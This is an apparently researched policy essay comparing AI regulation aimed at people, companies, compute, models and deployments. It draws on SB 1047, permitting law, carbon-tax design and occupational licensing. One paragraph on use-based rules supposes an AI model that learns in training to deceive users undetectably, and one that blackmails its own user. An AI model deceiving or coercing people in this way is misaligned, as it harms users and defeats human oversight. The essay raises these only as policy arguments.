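# Regulating people, models, compute or deployments as the object of AI oversight

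## The points at which AI can be regulated

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Each rule must attach to a point of control, which may be a person, a company, a quantity of computing power, a trained model, or one use of that model. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They fairly object that the press calls all of these "AI legislation", although a deepfake ban and a rule about rogue AI systems bind different people at different moments.

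### From chips to users

Following one system from start to finish makes the options easier to see. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model, and a bank later uses it to help decide loan applications.

AI development begins with engineers, who design the model and write the code to train it. A rule could apply to each engineer, as medical licensing applies to each doctor, or to the company that employs them. Lawyers call regulation entity-based when a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, triggers the rule.

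AI developers need chips, often thousands of them. By Curl and Rozenshtein's figures, Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, the manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and ASML supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to make them. A government can therefore regulate most of the world's AI hardware through a handful of firms, and the United States has used export controls on advanced chips to do this since late 2022. Most developers rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already measure each customer's usage for billing. Developers also need data, which they scrape from the web or get from outside suppliers. Several US states require data brokers to register.

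The next point is the training run, in which chips process the data and adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate that number in advance, so a rule about compute can take effect before the run starts, while a rule about the finished model can apply only once the weights exist and the model's capabilities have been tested.

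Before people can use a model's weights, a company such as a bank adds an interface, data connections, filters and other software. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of state bills from the International Center for Law & Economics, uses "model" for the weights and "system" for the wider product, and notes that state bills use both words loosely. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for systems, which leaves developers of models unsure what they must report.

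A deployment is the use of a model in a particular setting for a particular purpose, as when the bank uses the system on loan applications. At this stage a regulator can make demands that would make no sense earlier, such as requiring a loan officer to sign off on each refusal or the bank to keep a log of what the system recommended. (A developer can also deploy a model internally, for its own work, whether or not it releases the model.) Users come last, and ordinary law already binds them. For example, a lawyer has to check citations whether they came from a legal database or a chatbot. Curl and Rozenshtein add one more stage: the online marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks through which an AI system's output becomes a purchase, an errand or a broadcast.

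One company can operate at several of these stages. Google rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and deploys them in its Gemini products, so a law on "developers" and a law on "deployers" may both apply to it. The stage at which a rule applies also affects how precisely it can target particular uses. A limit on chip sales restricts climate modelling as much as weapons design, because sellers can't tell what a chip will compute. A bank that deploys an AI system knows exactly what the system is for, but regulating at that stage means overseeing a great many banks.

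### Trigger, duty-holder and gate

Laws with the same point of control can do different things, depending on what measurable fact brings someone under the rule (the trigger), who must then comply (the duty-holder), and whether any act requires permission first (the gate). People often confuse these, as the argument over California's SB 1047 shows. The state's legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

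The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined its scope by the properties of a model. It covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, and any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that the May 2024 text covered a model that passed 10^26 operations *or* could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final text required 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million. The May wording would have extended coverage to efficient models that reached high performance with less compute, while the final wording would have let large training runs drop out of the law as compute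 became cheaper.

The bill placed duties mainly on the developer, meaning whoever carried out the training. It also placed duties on operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether they intended to train one, and be able to shut the work down. A bank that only used someone else's covered model had none of these duties.

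The bill had no gate in the strict sense, because a developer did not need an official's approval to release a model. Before training, the developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, build the ability to shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and harms of similar gravity. The bill forbade release if the risk was unreasonable, but the developer made that judgement itself and had up to 30 days after first use or release to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance.

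The Attorney General could enforce the rules in court by seeking damages or an injunction. Where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, a developer also faced a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Adding one sentence that barred release until an agency had accepted the developer's assessment would have turned this into a gated regime with the same trigger and duty-holders.

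In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the bill's required safeguards as mostly having a policy, disclosing it and following it. The "mostly" is needed because the bill also banned releasing a model with unreasonable risk, which went further than disclosure. His summary is still more accurate than "licensing", which the bill did not contain.

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. This is an objection to the trigger, and a drafter could try to meet it with a better one; the May version's performance test was a step in that direction. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or makes critical decisions. Changing the threshold would not answer this objection, because it is an argument for regulating at the point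 of deployment. He conceded a good deal about the duties themselves, writing that California must adopt safety protocols and could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

A law's trigger and its duties can concern different things. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a statute that would apply to any developer with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, but whose duties would cover the whole company, including how it guards its algorithmic secrets and detects insider threats. Such a law would be partly model-based and partly company-based.

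### Licences, approvals, registration, metering and permits

Governments can use a fairly small set of tools at these points, and the tools differ in how much the regulated party must do before it can proceed.

| Tool | What the regulated party must do | What an official decides |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Show that it is fit to carry out an activity, then keep to the conditions | Whether this person or company may do the activity |
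| Approval | Submit evidence about one product or model, and wait | Whether that product or model may be released |
| Registration | Supply its identity and some specified facts | Usually nothing in advance |
| Metering | Measure how much of something it uses or supplies, and report it | Nothing, unless the amount passes a limit |
| Permit | Show that a particular use or project meets set conditions | Whether that use may go ahead |

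Statutes do not keep licences, approvals and registrations separate. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, defines "license" to include permits, certificates, approvals and registrations. The label in a bill's title is therefore a poor guide to what the bill requires. A more useful test is whether a person can proceed if the agency never replies. They cannot if they need a true licence or approval, but they can if they only had to register and have done so.

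Permits vary most, and Biber and Ruhl (2016) distinguish two kinds in *The Permit Power Revisited*. An agency writes a specific permit for one applicant after gathering facts about that applicant's plans. A general permit describes a category of activity and lets anyone who fits the description go ahead. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted the distinction in *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015) and recognised hybrids between the two. For AI, a general permit, which is close to an ordinary rule, might allow any customer-service chatbot that tells people they are talking to a machine, while a hospital that wanted software to make diagnoses would need a specific permit, which is close to an approval.

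AI policy already has examples or proposals for several of these. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and capacity, which amounts to registration. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Metering would cost relatively little to introduce at cloud providers, since their billing systems already count operations, chip-hours and energy. Some researchers have proposed a gate on compute, which SB 1047 did not include. Training runs above a set amount of compute would need a licence, and a cloud provider could not start one until the government agreed.

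A government can control the same thing at several points, as the United States does with the opioid painkiller oxycodone. State boards license doctors. The Food and Drug Administration approves each oxycodone product on evidence from its maker. The Drug Enforcement Administration limits how much of the substance manufacturers may produce each year and requires manufacturers, pharmacies and prescribers to register. A pharmacist needs a prescription for a named patient before dispensing the tablets. These controls apply separately to the practitioner, product, input and use, and each covers a gap in the others. Approving a drug does not prevent careless prescribing, for example, and doctors cannot check what went into a tablet.

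### From "models or uses" to companies and compute

The debate over what to regulate in AI began with only two options, the model and its uses. Britain chose early to regulate uses. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace this position to reports from 2017 and 2018 that saw no need for overarching AI rules and preferred to leave particular uses to existing regulators. In a July 2022 paper, the government wrote that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". It had already warned in its 2021 strategy that this approach could lead to contradictory rules across sectors and regulators with overlapping mandates.

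ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made that position harder to defend. The same general-purpose model could now be used in every sector, but no sector's regulator was responsible for it. Britain responded in 2023 by setting up an AI Safety Institute and hosting an international summit, but it passed no law on the development of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. Other governments moved towards regulating the model itself. Biden's order set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU's AI Act regulates both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk.

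Investors in AI start-ups objected to rules on AI development. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not separately regulate how hammers are made. On this view, rules on development burden small companies while changing nothing for criminals, who are already liable.

The analogy works well for fraud, where a person decides to do wrong and the model is the instrument, but badly when the danger comes from the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tendency to deceive, if one arises, would probably arise during training, and that users could seldom detect it. If an AI system blackmails its own user, a rule about use would bind the victim. They also doubt that use-based rules are the lighter option. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required impact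 assessments for AI that had a material effect on decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. It defined "decision" so broadly that, on their reading, a company might have needed an assessment for advertising a vacancy on social media. Ball had already made the general point in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. One overly broad bill does not show that every use-based law must be as broad, but it undercuts the assumption that regulating uses means regulating less.

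The debate widened because people were dissatisfied with both answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concluded that the large developer should be the main trigger for regulation. Anton Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, argues for aiming policy at inputs more generally, meaning the companies that build models and whoever controls the data and compute, because product rules such as liability address one harm at a time, with no way to weigh it against benefits elsewhere. Meanwhile, export controls had made chips a point of control in practice.

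In May 2026 the computer scientist Ion Stoica objected to capability-based rules under the headline *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. His comparison has some force against a law that would ban a model because of a test score. It has much less against duties like those in SB 1047, which required developers to test their models and take reasonable care. New drivers also have to pass a test, and this doesn't imply that they have done anything wrong.

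## How to judge a point of control

A point of control has to track risk closely and resist evasion. Otherwise, a rule can miss most of the danger, or the people it covers can easily escape it. Timing and cost also matter, because a well-aimed rule can still take effect too late or cost more than the harm it prevents.

### Tracking risk

To judge how well a rule tracks risk, a drafter needs to know what share of the total risk it covers and what share of the activity it regulates is harmless. Suppose developers release 100 models in a hypothetical year, of which four are equally dangerous and the rest are harmless. A low threshold that covers 20 models, including all four dangerous ones, covers all the risk, but 80% of the models it regulates are harmless. A higher threshold covers five models, three of them dangerous. Only 40% of the models it regulates are harmless, but it misses a quarter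 of the risk.

Which error is worse depends on what the rule demands. Regulating 16 harmless models is a small burden if developers only have to send in a form, but a large one if each model has to wait a year for approval. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore proposes using a crude, easy-to-apply threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, then basing the required safeguards on what that scrutiny finds.

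Regulators can seldom measure risk directly, so they measure a proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) sorts the possible thresholds into four kinds. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047.

| What the threshold measures | A possible version for AI | The report's example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
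| The cost | Computing cost of training | The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

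The Clean Air Act is an odd example of a cost threshold, because tons of pollutant measure harm much more closely than training spending does. The lead limit tracks risk best of the four, since the laboratory measures the substance that poisons the child. AI has no equivalent yet. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could help an attacker, but the danger also depends on who can use the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

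Bommasani and colleagues advise starting from the purpose of the rule. A law meant to spare start-ups could exempt companies by headcount or revenue, while a law against misuse should look at tests of the relevant capabilities. They warn against general measures of company size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model, while a headcount rule would catch large firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. (This objection has less force against a threshold based on spending on AI research, which would leave most of those firms out.)

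The report also considers when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A less accurate proxy often does better on these practical criteria. The number of users is a good indicator of a model's impact, but nobody knows it before release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know it. Training compute is known early, which is a large part of its appeal, although the report concludes that lawmakers shouldn't use it alone.

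### Resisting evasion

How easily people can evade a rule depends on how visible the activity is, how many parties the regulator must watch, how easily the activity can move elsewhere, and whether avoiding the rule also removes the danger. Economists have studied most of these factors for carbon taxes, which can be applied "upstream", near the start of the supply chain, or "downstream", near where the pollution is emitted.

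Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, recommend taxing carbon upstream. A given unit of fossil fuel releases the same amount of carbon wherever it burns, so a tax on the fuel is almost exactly a tax on the emissions. There are also far fewer producers than consumers. The United States had 146 operating oil refineries and 247 million registered vehicles. It had almost 450,000 gas wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93% of gas production. They estimate that the government could cover about 80% of US emissions by collecting from fewer than 3,000 taxpayers, and almost 90% at a modest extra cost.

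The number of collection points has since fallen. Tsai (2026), in *Accounting burden in carbon tax, cap and trade, CBAM*, counts roughly 1,200 refineries, coal mines and gas-processing plants. A tax collected at these sites could cover about 76% of US greenhouse gas emissions. A scheme for large factories and power stations would involve at least 8,000 facilities and cover only about 41%.

Moving upstream does not always mean fewer parties, though. Mansur (2012), in *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, counts about 150 US refineries, 390 major wholesale terminals, 105,000 filling stations and 244 million vehicles in the petrol supply chain, but notes that more firms extract oil worldwide than own American refineries. The stage with the fewest parties is therefore refining, partway along the chain. The AI supply chain is also narrowest partway along, at the few firms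 behind advanced chips.

Counting parties can't settle the matter by itself, because a rule far from the harm gives people no reason to use some of the best ways of preventing it. Mansur's example is sulphur dioxide. Power stations can cut it by burning cleaner coal or by installing scrubbers, which remove it from the exhaust. A tax on the sulphur in coal would have encouraged the first and done nothing for the second. Mansur puts the trade-off in a short formula: choose the stage *v* that minimises

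AddCost_v + l_v × κ

where AddCost_v is the extra cost of ignoring solutions such as scrubbers, l_v is the number of parties at that stage, and κ is the cost of monitoring each one. If monitoring becomes cheap enough, the best stage can move closer to the harm. Mansur thought that even regulating 250 million vehicles might become feasible.

Metcalf and Weisbach similarly argue that the government should extend a tax to more emission sources until the benefit of extending it a little further equals the extra administrative cost. They would include cement plants and steel mills, which are large and few, but doubt that a tax could realistically reach methane leaks from gas fields.

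The comparison with carbon only partly supports regulating AI upstream. It is a good argument for dealing with a few large suppliers, but the carbon in a barrel of oil nearly fixes the emissions from burning it, whereas the same computing power can serve harmless or dangerous projects. Like scrubbers on a smokestack, filters on what a released model will answer and monitoring for misuse can reduce harm downstream, but a rule that only limited compute would give developers no credit for using them.

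Activity can also move to places the rule doesn't reach, which economists call leakage. Weisbach and Kortum (2023) explain that a tax on emissions from domestic production lowers demand for fossil fuels, which lowers the world price of energy, so foreigners use more. A tax on domestic extraction raises the world price instead. *Vertical Targeting and Leakage in Carbon Policy* (Bushnell and Mansur, 2011) presents a model in which regulating polluters directly can increase foreign emissions, while regulating either upstream or downstream of them reduces foreign emissions. The choice of stage can therefore change the direction of the effect abroad as well as its size. Similarly, an AI rule that led American developers to buy fewer chips might make chips cheaper for developers elsewhere.

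Mansur distinguishes leakage from "reshuffling", in which firms produce what they did before but sell it to different customers. If a state requires clean electricity, generators can send it their clean power and sell their dirty power to neighboring states. An AI company could likewise offer a carefully tested model in a strict jurisdiction and an untested one everywhere else. It would appear fully compliant in the strict jurisdiction without making people in other jurisdictions any safer.

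### Gatekeepers

When wrongdoers are hard to reach, a government can sometimes regulate someone they depend on. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines laws that impose liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. A cloud provider could play this role in AI, because a developer without its own chips can't train a large model unless a provider rents it computing power.

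Boatright (2007), in a talk on financial intermediaries, summarised Kraakman's conditions for imposing a duty on gatekeepers: punishing wrongdoers directly doesn't deter them, the market gives gatekeepers too little reason to act, and the law can induce gatekeepers to deter reliably at low cost. The last condition is the hardest for cloud providers to meet. They can easily cut off a customer, but they can't reliably stop dangerous training runs unless they can tell them from harmless ones.

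A convenient gatekeeper is not enough to justify regulating one. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) objects that a gatekeeper rule must deter wrongdoing at lower cost than liability for the individuals and firms responsible, which is very hard to show. The objection is fairly strong for the largest AI developers, which are easy to find and have money to lose. It is weaker for an anonymous customer abroad, or where the possible damage far exceeds anything the developer could pay.

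A gatekeeper is also useful only as long as people need it. Jonathan Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) describes how American courts and legislators dealt with online defamation and copyright infringement by relying on the companies that carried, hosted or indexed the material. Newer peer-to-peer software then let users exchange files directly, often leaving no central service to shut down. Zittrain expected pressure to shift to the software's developers. Similarly, people who can run a capable model on their own machines no longer need a cloud provider.

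### Timing and what the rule requires

Regulators tend to know least about a model when they have the most power to change it, since test results come only after training and evidence of actual harm usually comes only after release. Some duties have to apply before that information is available. A developer has to secure its weights before someone steals them, and Bommasani and colleagues note that a company can hardly follow rules about training data if it learns only after deployment that they apply. Other duties, such as reporting accidents, make sense only later.

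The available information also limits what a regulator can require. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three approaches. A government can require a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, if it can measure results well. It can prescribe a technology if firms have similar operations that change slowly. If it can do neither, it can use management-based regulation, which requires each firm to analyse its own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

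Food safety shows why a government might choose the last approach. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they could control them, set limits and keep records. Inspectors could review these plans, but firms didn't need advance approval.

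Frontier AI fits the conditions for this approach well, since models change quickly and nobody can measure most of the harms directly. SB 1047's duty to write and follow a safety protocol took this approach. The risk is that companies produce little but paperwork. Massachusetts, for example, required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but didn't require them to carry out the plan. Coglianese and Nash found in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. A modest figure is probably the right starting estimate for the effect of a similar duty on AI developers.

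### A simple model

These considerations fit into a rough formula:

**risk reduction = c × q × e × (1 − s)**

Here *c* is the share of total risk that the rule covers, *q* is the share of that risk for which people comply, *e* is the proportion by which the required safeguards reduce risk when people comply, and *s* is the share of the activity that relocates to escape the rule. Because the terms multiply, a very low value of *c*, *q* or *e* keeps the result low, however high the other two are. Pollution officials already work with similar quantities. US emissions-reporting rules, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, include a control measure's reduction efficiency, its effectiveness and its "penetration", which correspond roughly to *e*, *q* and *c*.

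This example uses invented numbers to compare an upstream rule, which covers a few large developers, with a rule that covers everyone who deploys AI in a risky setting.

| | c | q | e | s | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream rule | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Deployment rule | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The deployment rule covers more of the risk than the upstream rule and requires better safeguards, but it removes less than half as much risk because most deployers don't comply. Low compliance is a realistic worry where there are many small users, particularly if each decides for itself whether the rule applies. The deployment rule would need about 67% compliance to match the upstream rule.

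The ranking also depends heavily on coverage, *c*. With its other values fixed, the upstream rule removes 0.4275 × *c* of the risk, which is less than the deployment rule removes once *c* drops below about 0.36. People who agree about everything else should therefore prefer the upstream rule if they think most AI risk comes from large training runs, and the deployment rule if they think most of it comes from small models or careless use. Much of the disagreement over SB 1047 was about where most of the risk comes from.

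The formula omits the cost of the rule and the harmless activity it burdens, so a ban on all AI would score very well. It also omits timing and treats the four quantities as independent, which they aren't. For example, if stricter safeguards raised the upstream rule's *e* to 0.7 but drove 40% of the activity abroad, the total would fall slightly, to 0.32. The relocated activity may also become more dangerous if it moves somewhere with weaker security.

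Compliance is also easy to misread, because *q* has to be weighted by risk. If 19 out of 20 developers obey but the one that refuses accounts for half the covered risk, *q* is 0.5, even though a regulator might report 95% compliance. The upstream rule then removes only 18% of the total risk.

Rules can also change how hard companies look for problems. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998) reviews work by Jennifer Arlen showing that a firm may monitor its employees less if what it discovers could be used to hold it liable. A developer that has to report dangerous capabilities has a similar reason not to search for them. One remedy Kraakman discusses is to make firms liable for failing to take reasonable steps to monitor. For AI, this would mean requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities as well as report them.

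### Why a proxy gets worse

A proxy usually tracks risk best before anyone regulates it. Developers choose their headcount, budgets and training methods for ordinary business reasons, and some of these choices correlate with risk. Once a rule attaches duties to one of them, developers have a reason to change it and will look for the easiest way to do so. Those who can get under the threshold without giving up any capability will tend to go first. The models below the threshold then become more dangerous on average, even though nobody has broken the law. Economists call this effect Goodhart's law.

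How quickly the proxy becomes unreliable depends on what people must give up to avoid the rule. A toymaker that gets under a lead limit has reduced the lead in its toys, which is the law's purpose. But a company that gets under a limit of 50 employees by moving some of them to a contractor has not changed its model. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute limit is more like the lead limit, because a developer that trains with less compute will generally get a less capable and therefore less risky model.

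They accept that better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but call this ordinary technical progress rather than active circumvention. The distinction matters for judging whether a developer acted in bad faith, but *c* falls either way. If the upstream rule in the example lost a fifth of its remaining coverage each year, *c* would fall from 0.8 to about 0.33 after four years, and the deployment rule would have overtaken the upstream rule.

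Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as update the number. Lowering a compute threshold can make up for more efficient training, though it also means regulating more harmless models. It doesn't help if compute no longer has much to do with risk. The EU's AI Act allows some of this flexibility. Regulators may also consider capability tests and the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model that falls below the compute threshold.

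## Licensing the people who build or use AI

Practitioner licensing regulates individuals. The government forbids anyone without a licence to do a particular activity, and people must pass an examination to get one. Holders must renew the licence and can lose it for misconduct. Such licences are an obvious model for AI because nuclear power and medicine both depend on them, but the two fields use them quite differently.

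### Reactor operators and physicians

In the United States, each person who operates the controls of a nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Operators' Licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines controls as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away. This definition makes it easy to tell who needs a licence. Trainees may operate the controls only under the direction of a licensed operator who is present.

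According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), applicants for a license to operate a nuclear reactor need several years of related experience and a company that wants to employ them at its plant. The company must show that they have completed its training and made at least five significant changes to reactivity or power, on the real controls or a matching simulator. They then take a medical examination, a written exam on subjects from reactor theory to emergency procedures, and a practical test. The company can set and mark the written exam itself, but the NRC must approve it first.

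After they are licensed, power-plant operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they return to the controls. Operators also take an operating test every year and a medical examination every two years. The licence covers only the facility it names, and expires after six years or when the operator leaves the job. The Commission can revoke it for false statements, breaches of its conditions or conduct that the Commission considers hazardous, and wilful violations can be crimes.

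A physician's licence is much broader. It covers the practice of medicine throughout a state, and doctors keep it when they change hospitals. State boards can respond to misconduct with anything from a reprimand to revocation, according to *About Physician Discipline* by the Federation of State Medical Boards. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* (McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the boards discipline about 0.5% of physicians a year and impose severe sanctions on about 0.1%.

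Professional discipline can fail badly when oversight is weak. In 2010 a nurse told Michigan's board that Farid Fata, a cancer doctor, was giving patients drugs they didn't need. A year later the state replied that it had found no wrongdoing. Fata went on harming patients until 2013, when an office manager's lawsuit brought in federal investigators. He was later sentenced to 45 years in prison. McIntosh and colleagues also cite a study of 280 cases of egregious wrongdoing by doctors, 97% of which involved repeated offences. Depending on the type of offence, 20 to 39% of the doctors practised again after the investigation, some of them in a new state.

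An examination could not have stopped Fata, who misdiagnosed patients on purpose. Licensing exams screen for competence, so protection against bad intentions has to come from colleagues, records and a regulator that acts on complaints. A reactor operator works in a crew, on equipment that the plant monitors constantly, so misconduct is harder to hide than in a consulting room.

### What licensing does to quality and price

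The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced maternal mortality by 7 to 8%.

For modern doctors, researchers can at least test whether licensing exam scores are related to patient outcomes. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) linked the scores of 1,744 Pennsylvania physicians to the records of 150,907 hospital patients with heart attacks, strokes and three other common conditions. After adjusting for patient, physician and hospital characteristics, the study found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of the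 patient dying in hospital. At the sample's average death rate of 2.7%, that is roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

The study comes from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-owns the exam. Every doctor in it had passed, so it compares high scorers with low scorers and can't show how unlicensed doctors would perform. Mortality varied more with the hospital (about 12% of the variation) than with the individual physician (about 5%). Exam results may also partly predict conduct. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* reports that doctors who did poorly on two British postgraduate exams were more likely to be sanctioned.

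Results are less favourable in occupations where mistakes are rarely fatal. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compares the same occupations, such as opticians and dental assistants, in states that license them and states that don't, allowing for general differences between states and between occupations. Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. Customers valued the licensed work more, but this offset only 80% of the price increase. The total value that workers and customers got from the occupation fell by about 12%.

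Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, also found that stricter licensing rules went with less competition and higher prices, but no greater customer satisfaction, in transactions on a large home-improvement platform. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, lists earlier studies in its *Appendix C*. Several found that licensing had no effect on quality, including studies of teachers, dentists and nurse practitioners.

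Even where a licence is clearly justified, the profession can use it to keep out competitors. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) quotes figures from economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson showing that the US population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. Yet applicants have outnumbered places by more than two to one every year since 2003. The US has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

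These results don't transfer directly to AI. Kleiner and Soltas measure the benefit of a licence by what customers will pay for it, and assume that the work affects no one else. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for construction, where a passer-by can get hurt. It fails more seriously for frontier AI, because most victims of an AI-assisted attack would never have been the developer's customers. They also stress that their main estimates don't apply to physicians, and a rough extrapolation suggests that licensing raises welfare in occupations that every state licenses. The drawbacks of licensing probably do apply to AI. Required training delays entry and leaves fewer people in the field, and a licence for AI research would also keep out safety researchers unless its drafters exempted them.

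### The attempt to license software engineers

In 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). The state's licensing board had asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society to help define what an exam should test. The ACM refused. Its council resolved in May 1999 that licensing was "premature and would not be effective" against unreliable software, and in June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the committee it ran with the IEEE Computer Society. Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, explained that the public would take a licence as an assurance that the holder could produce dependable software, and that the field knew too little to give that assurance.

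An ACM task force on safety-critical software had also examined how licensing would work in practice. Its chairs wrote in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that candidates would have to pass a general engineering exam that included fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The examiners updated their papers about every three years, too slowly for computing, and used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had challenged subjective marking in court. Nearly all states also exempted engineers who worked for a company, so almost no one who wrote safety-critical software would have needed a licence.

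One supporter gave a reasonable answer to the complaint about immaturity, arguing in Communications of the ACM that licensing should not wait for a discipline to mature because it had helped other disciplines to do so. In Texas, however, the licence seems to have had little effect. Teachers at Rice University later reported, also in Communications of the ACM, that no student had asked about it in four years and that it was "basically invisible" in the state's software industry.

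A national exam followed in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs US engineering exams, announced in 2018 that 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings and that only 19 had registered for the next one. It held the last exam in April 2019. IEEE-USA blamed the low turnout on the general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first. That was an obstacle, but the exemption for employees probably mattered more, because most programmers could do the same work without the licence.

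### Licensing AI practitioners

Several people have since proposed something similar for AI. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, and that the profession should write its own technical standards and discipline its members. BCS, the British professional body for computing, recommended in 2024 that everyone in a high-stakes technology role, especially in AI, be a registered professional. Voluntary certificates exist, such as the International Association of Privacy Professionals' qualification in AI governance, but anyone can work in AI without one.

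Drafters of a mandatory licence would first have to define the activity that requires one. "Training a neural network" would be too broad, because it would cover students doing homework. "Training a frontier model" is narrower, but drafters would have to define it by compute, cost or capability, and the practitioner licence would then have the same weaknesses as the measure they chose. An exam would also need agreed content. The NRC bases its questions on a systematic analysis of what operators do at each plant, but methods for making AI models safe are still changing quickly.

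Teamwork makes it hard to decide who needs the licence. The ACM task force asked whether a licence should cover people who write requirements, test software or manage projects. Building a frontier model involves at least as many roles, from collecting data to running the cluster. There may be no single person who understands the whole system, and a dangerous capability can emerge even if everyone does their job competently.

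National borders also make licensing AI researchers harder. A doctor usually has to be where the patient is, or at least deal with that patient, so a local licensing board has some power over the doctor. But AI researchers can publish a method that people use anywhere, or move to a country that doesn't require a licence.

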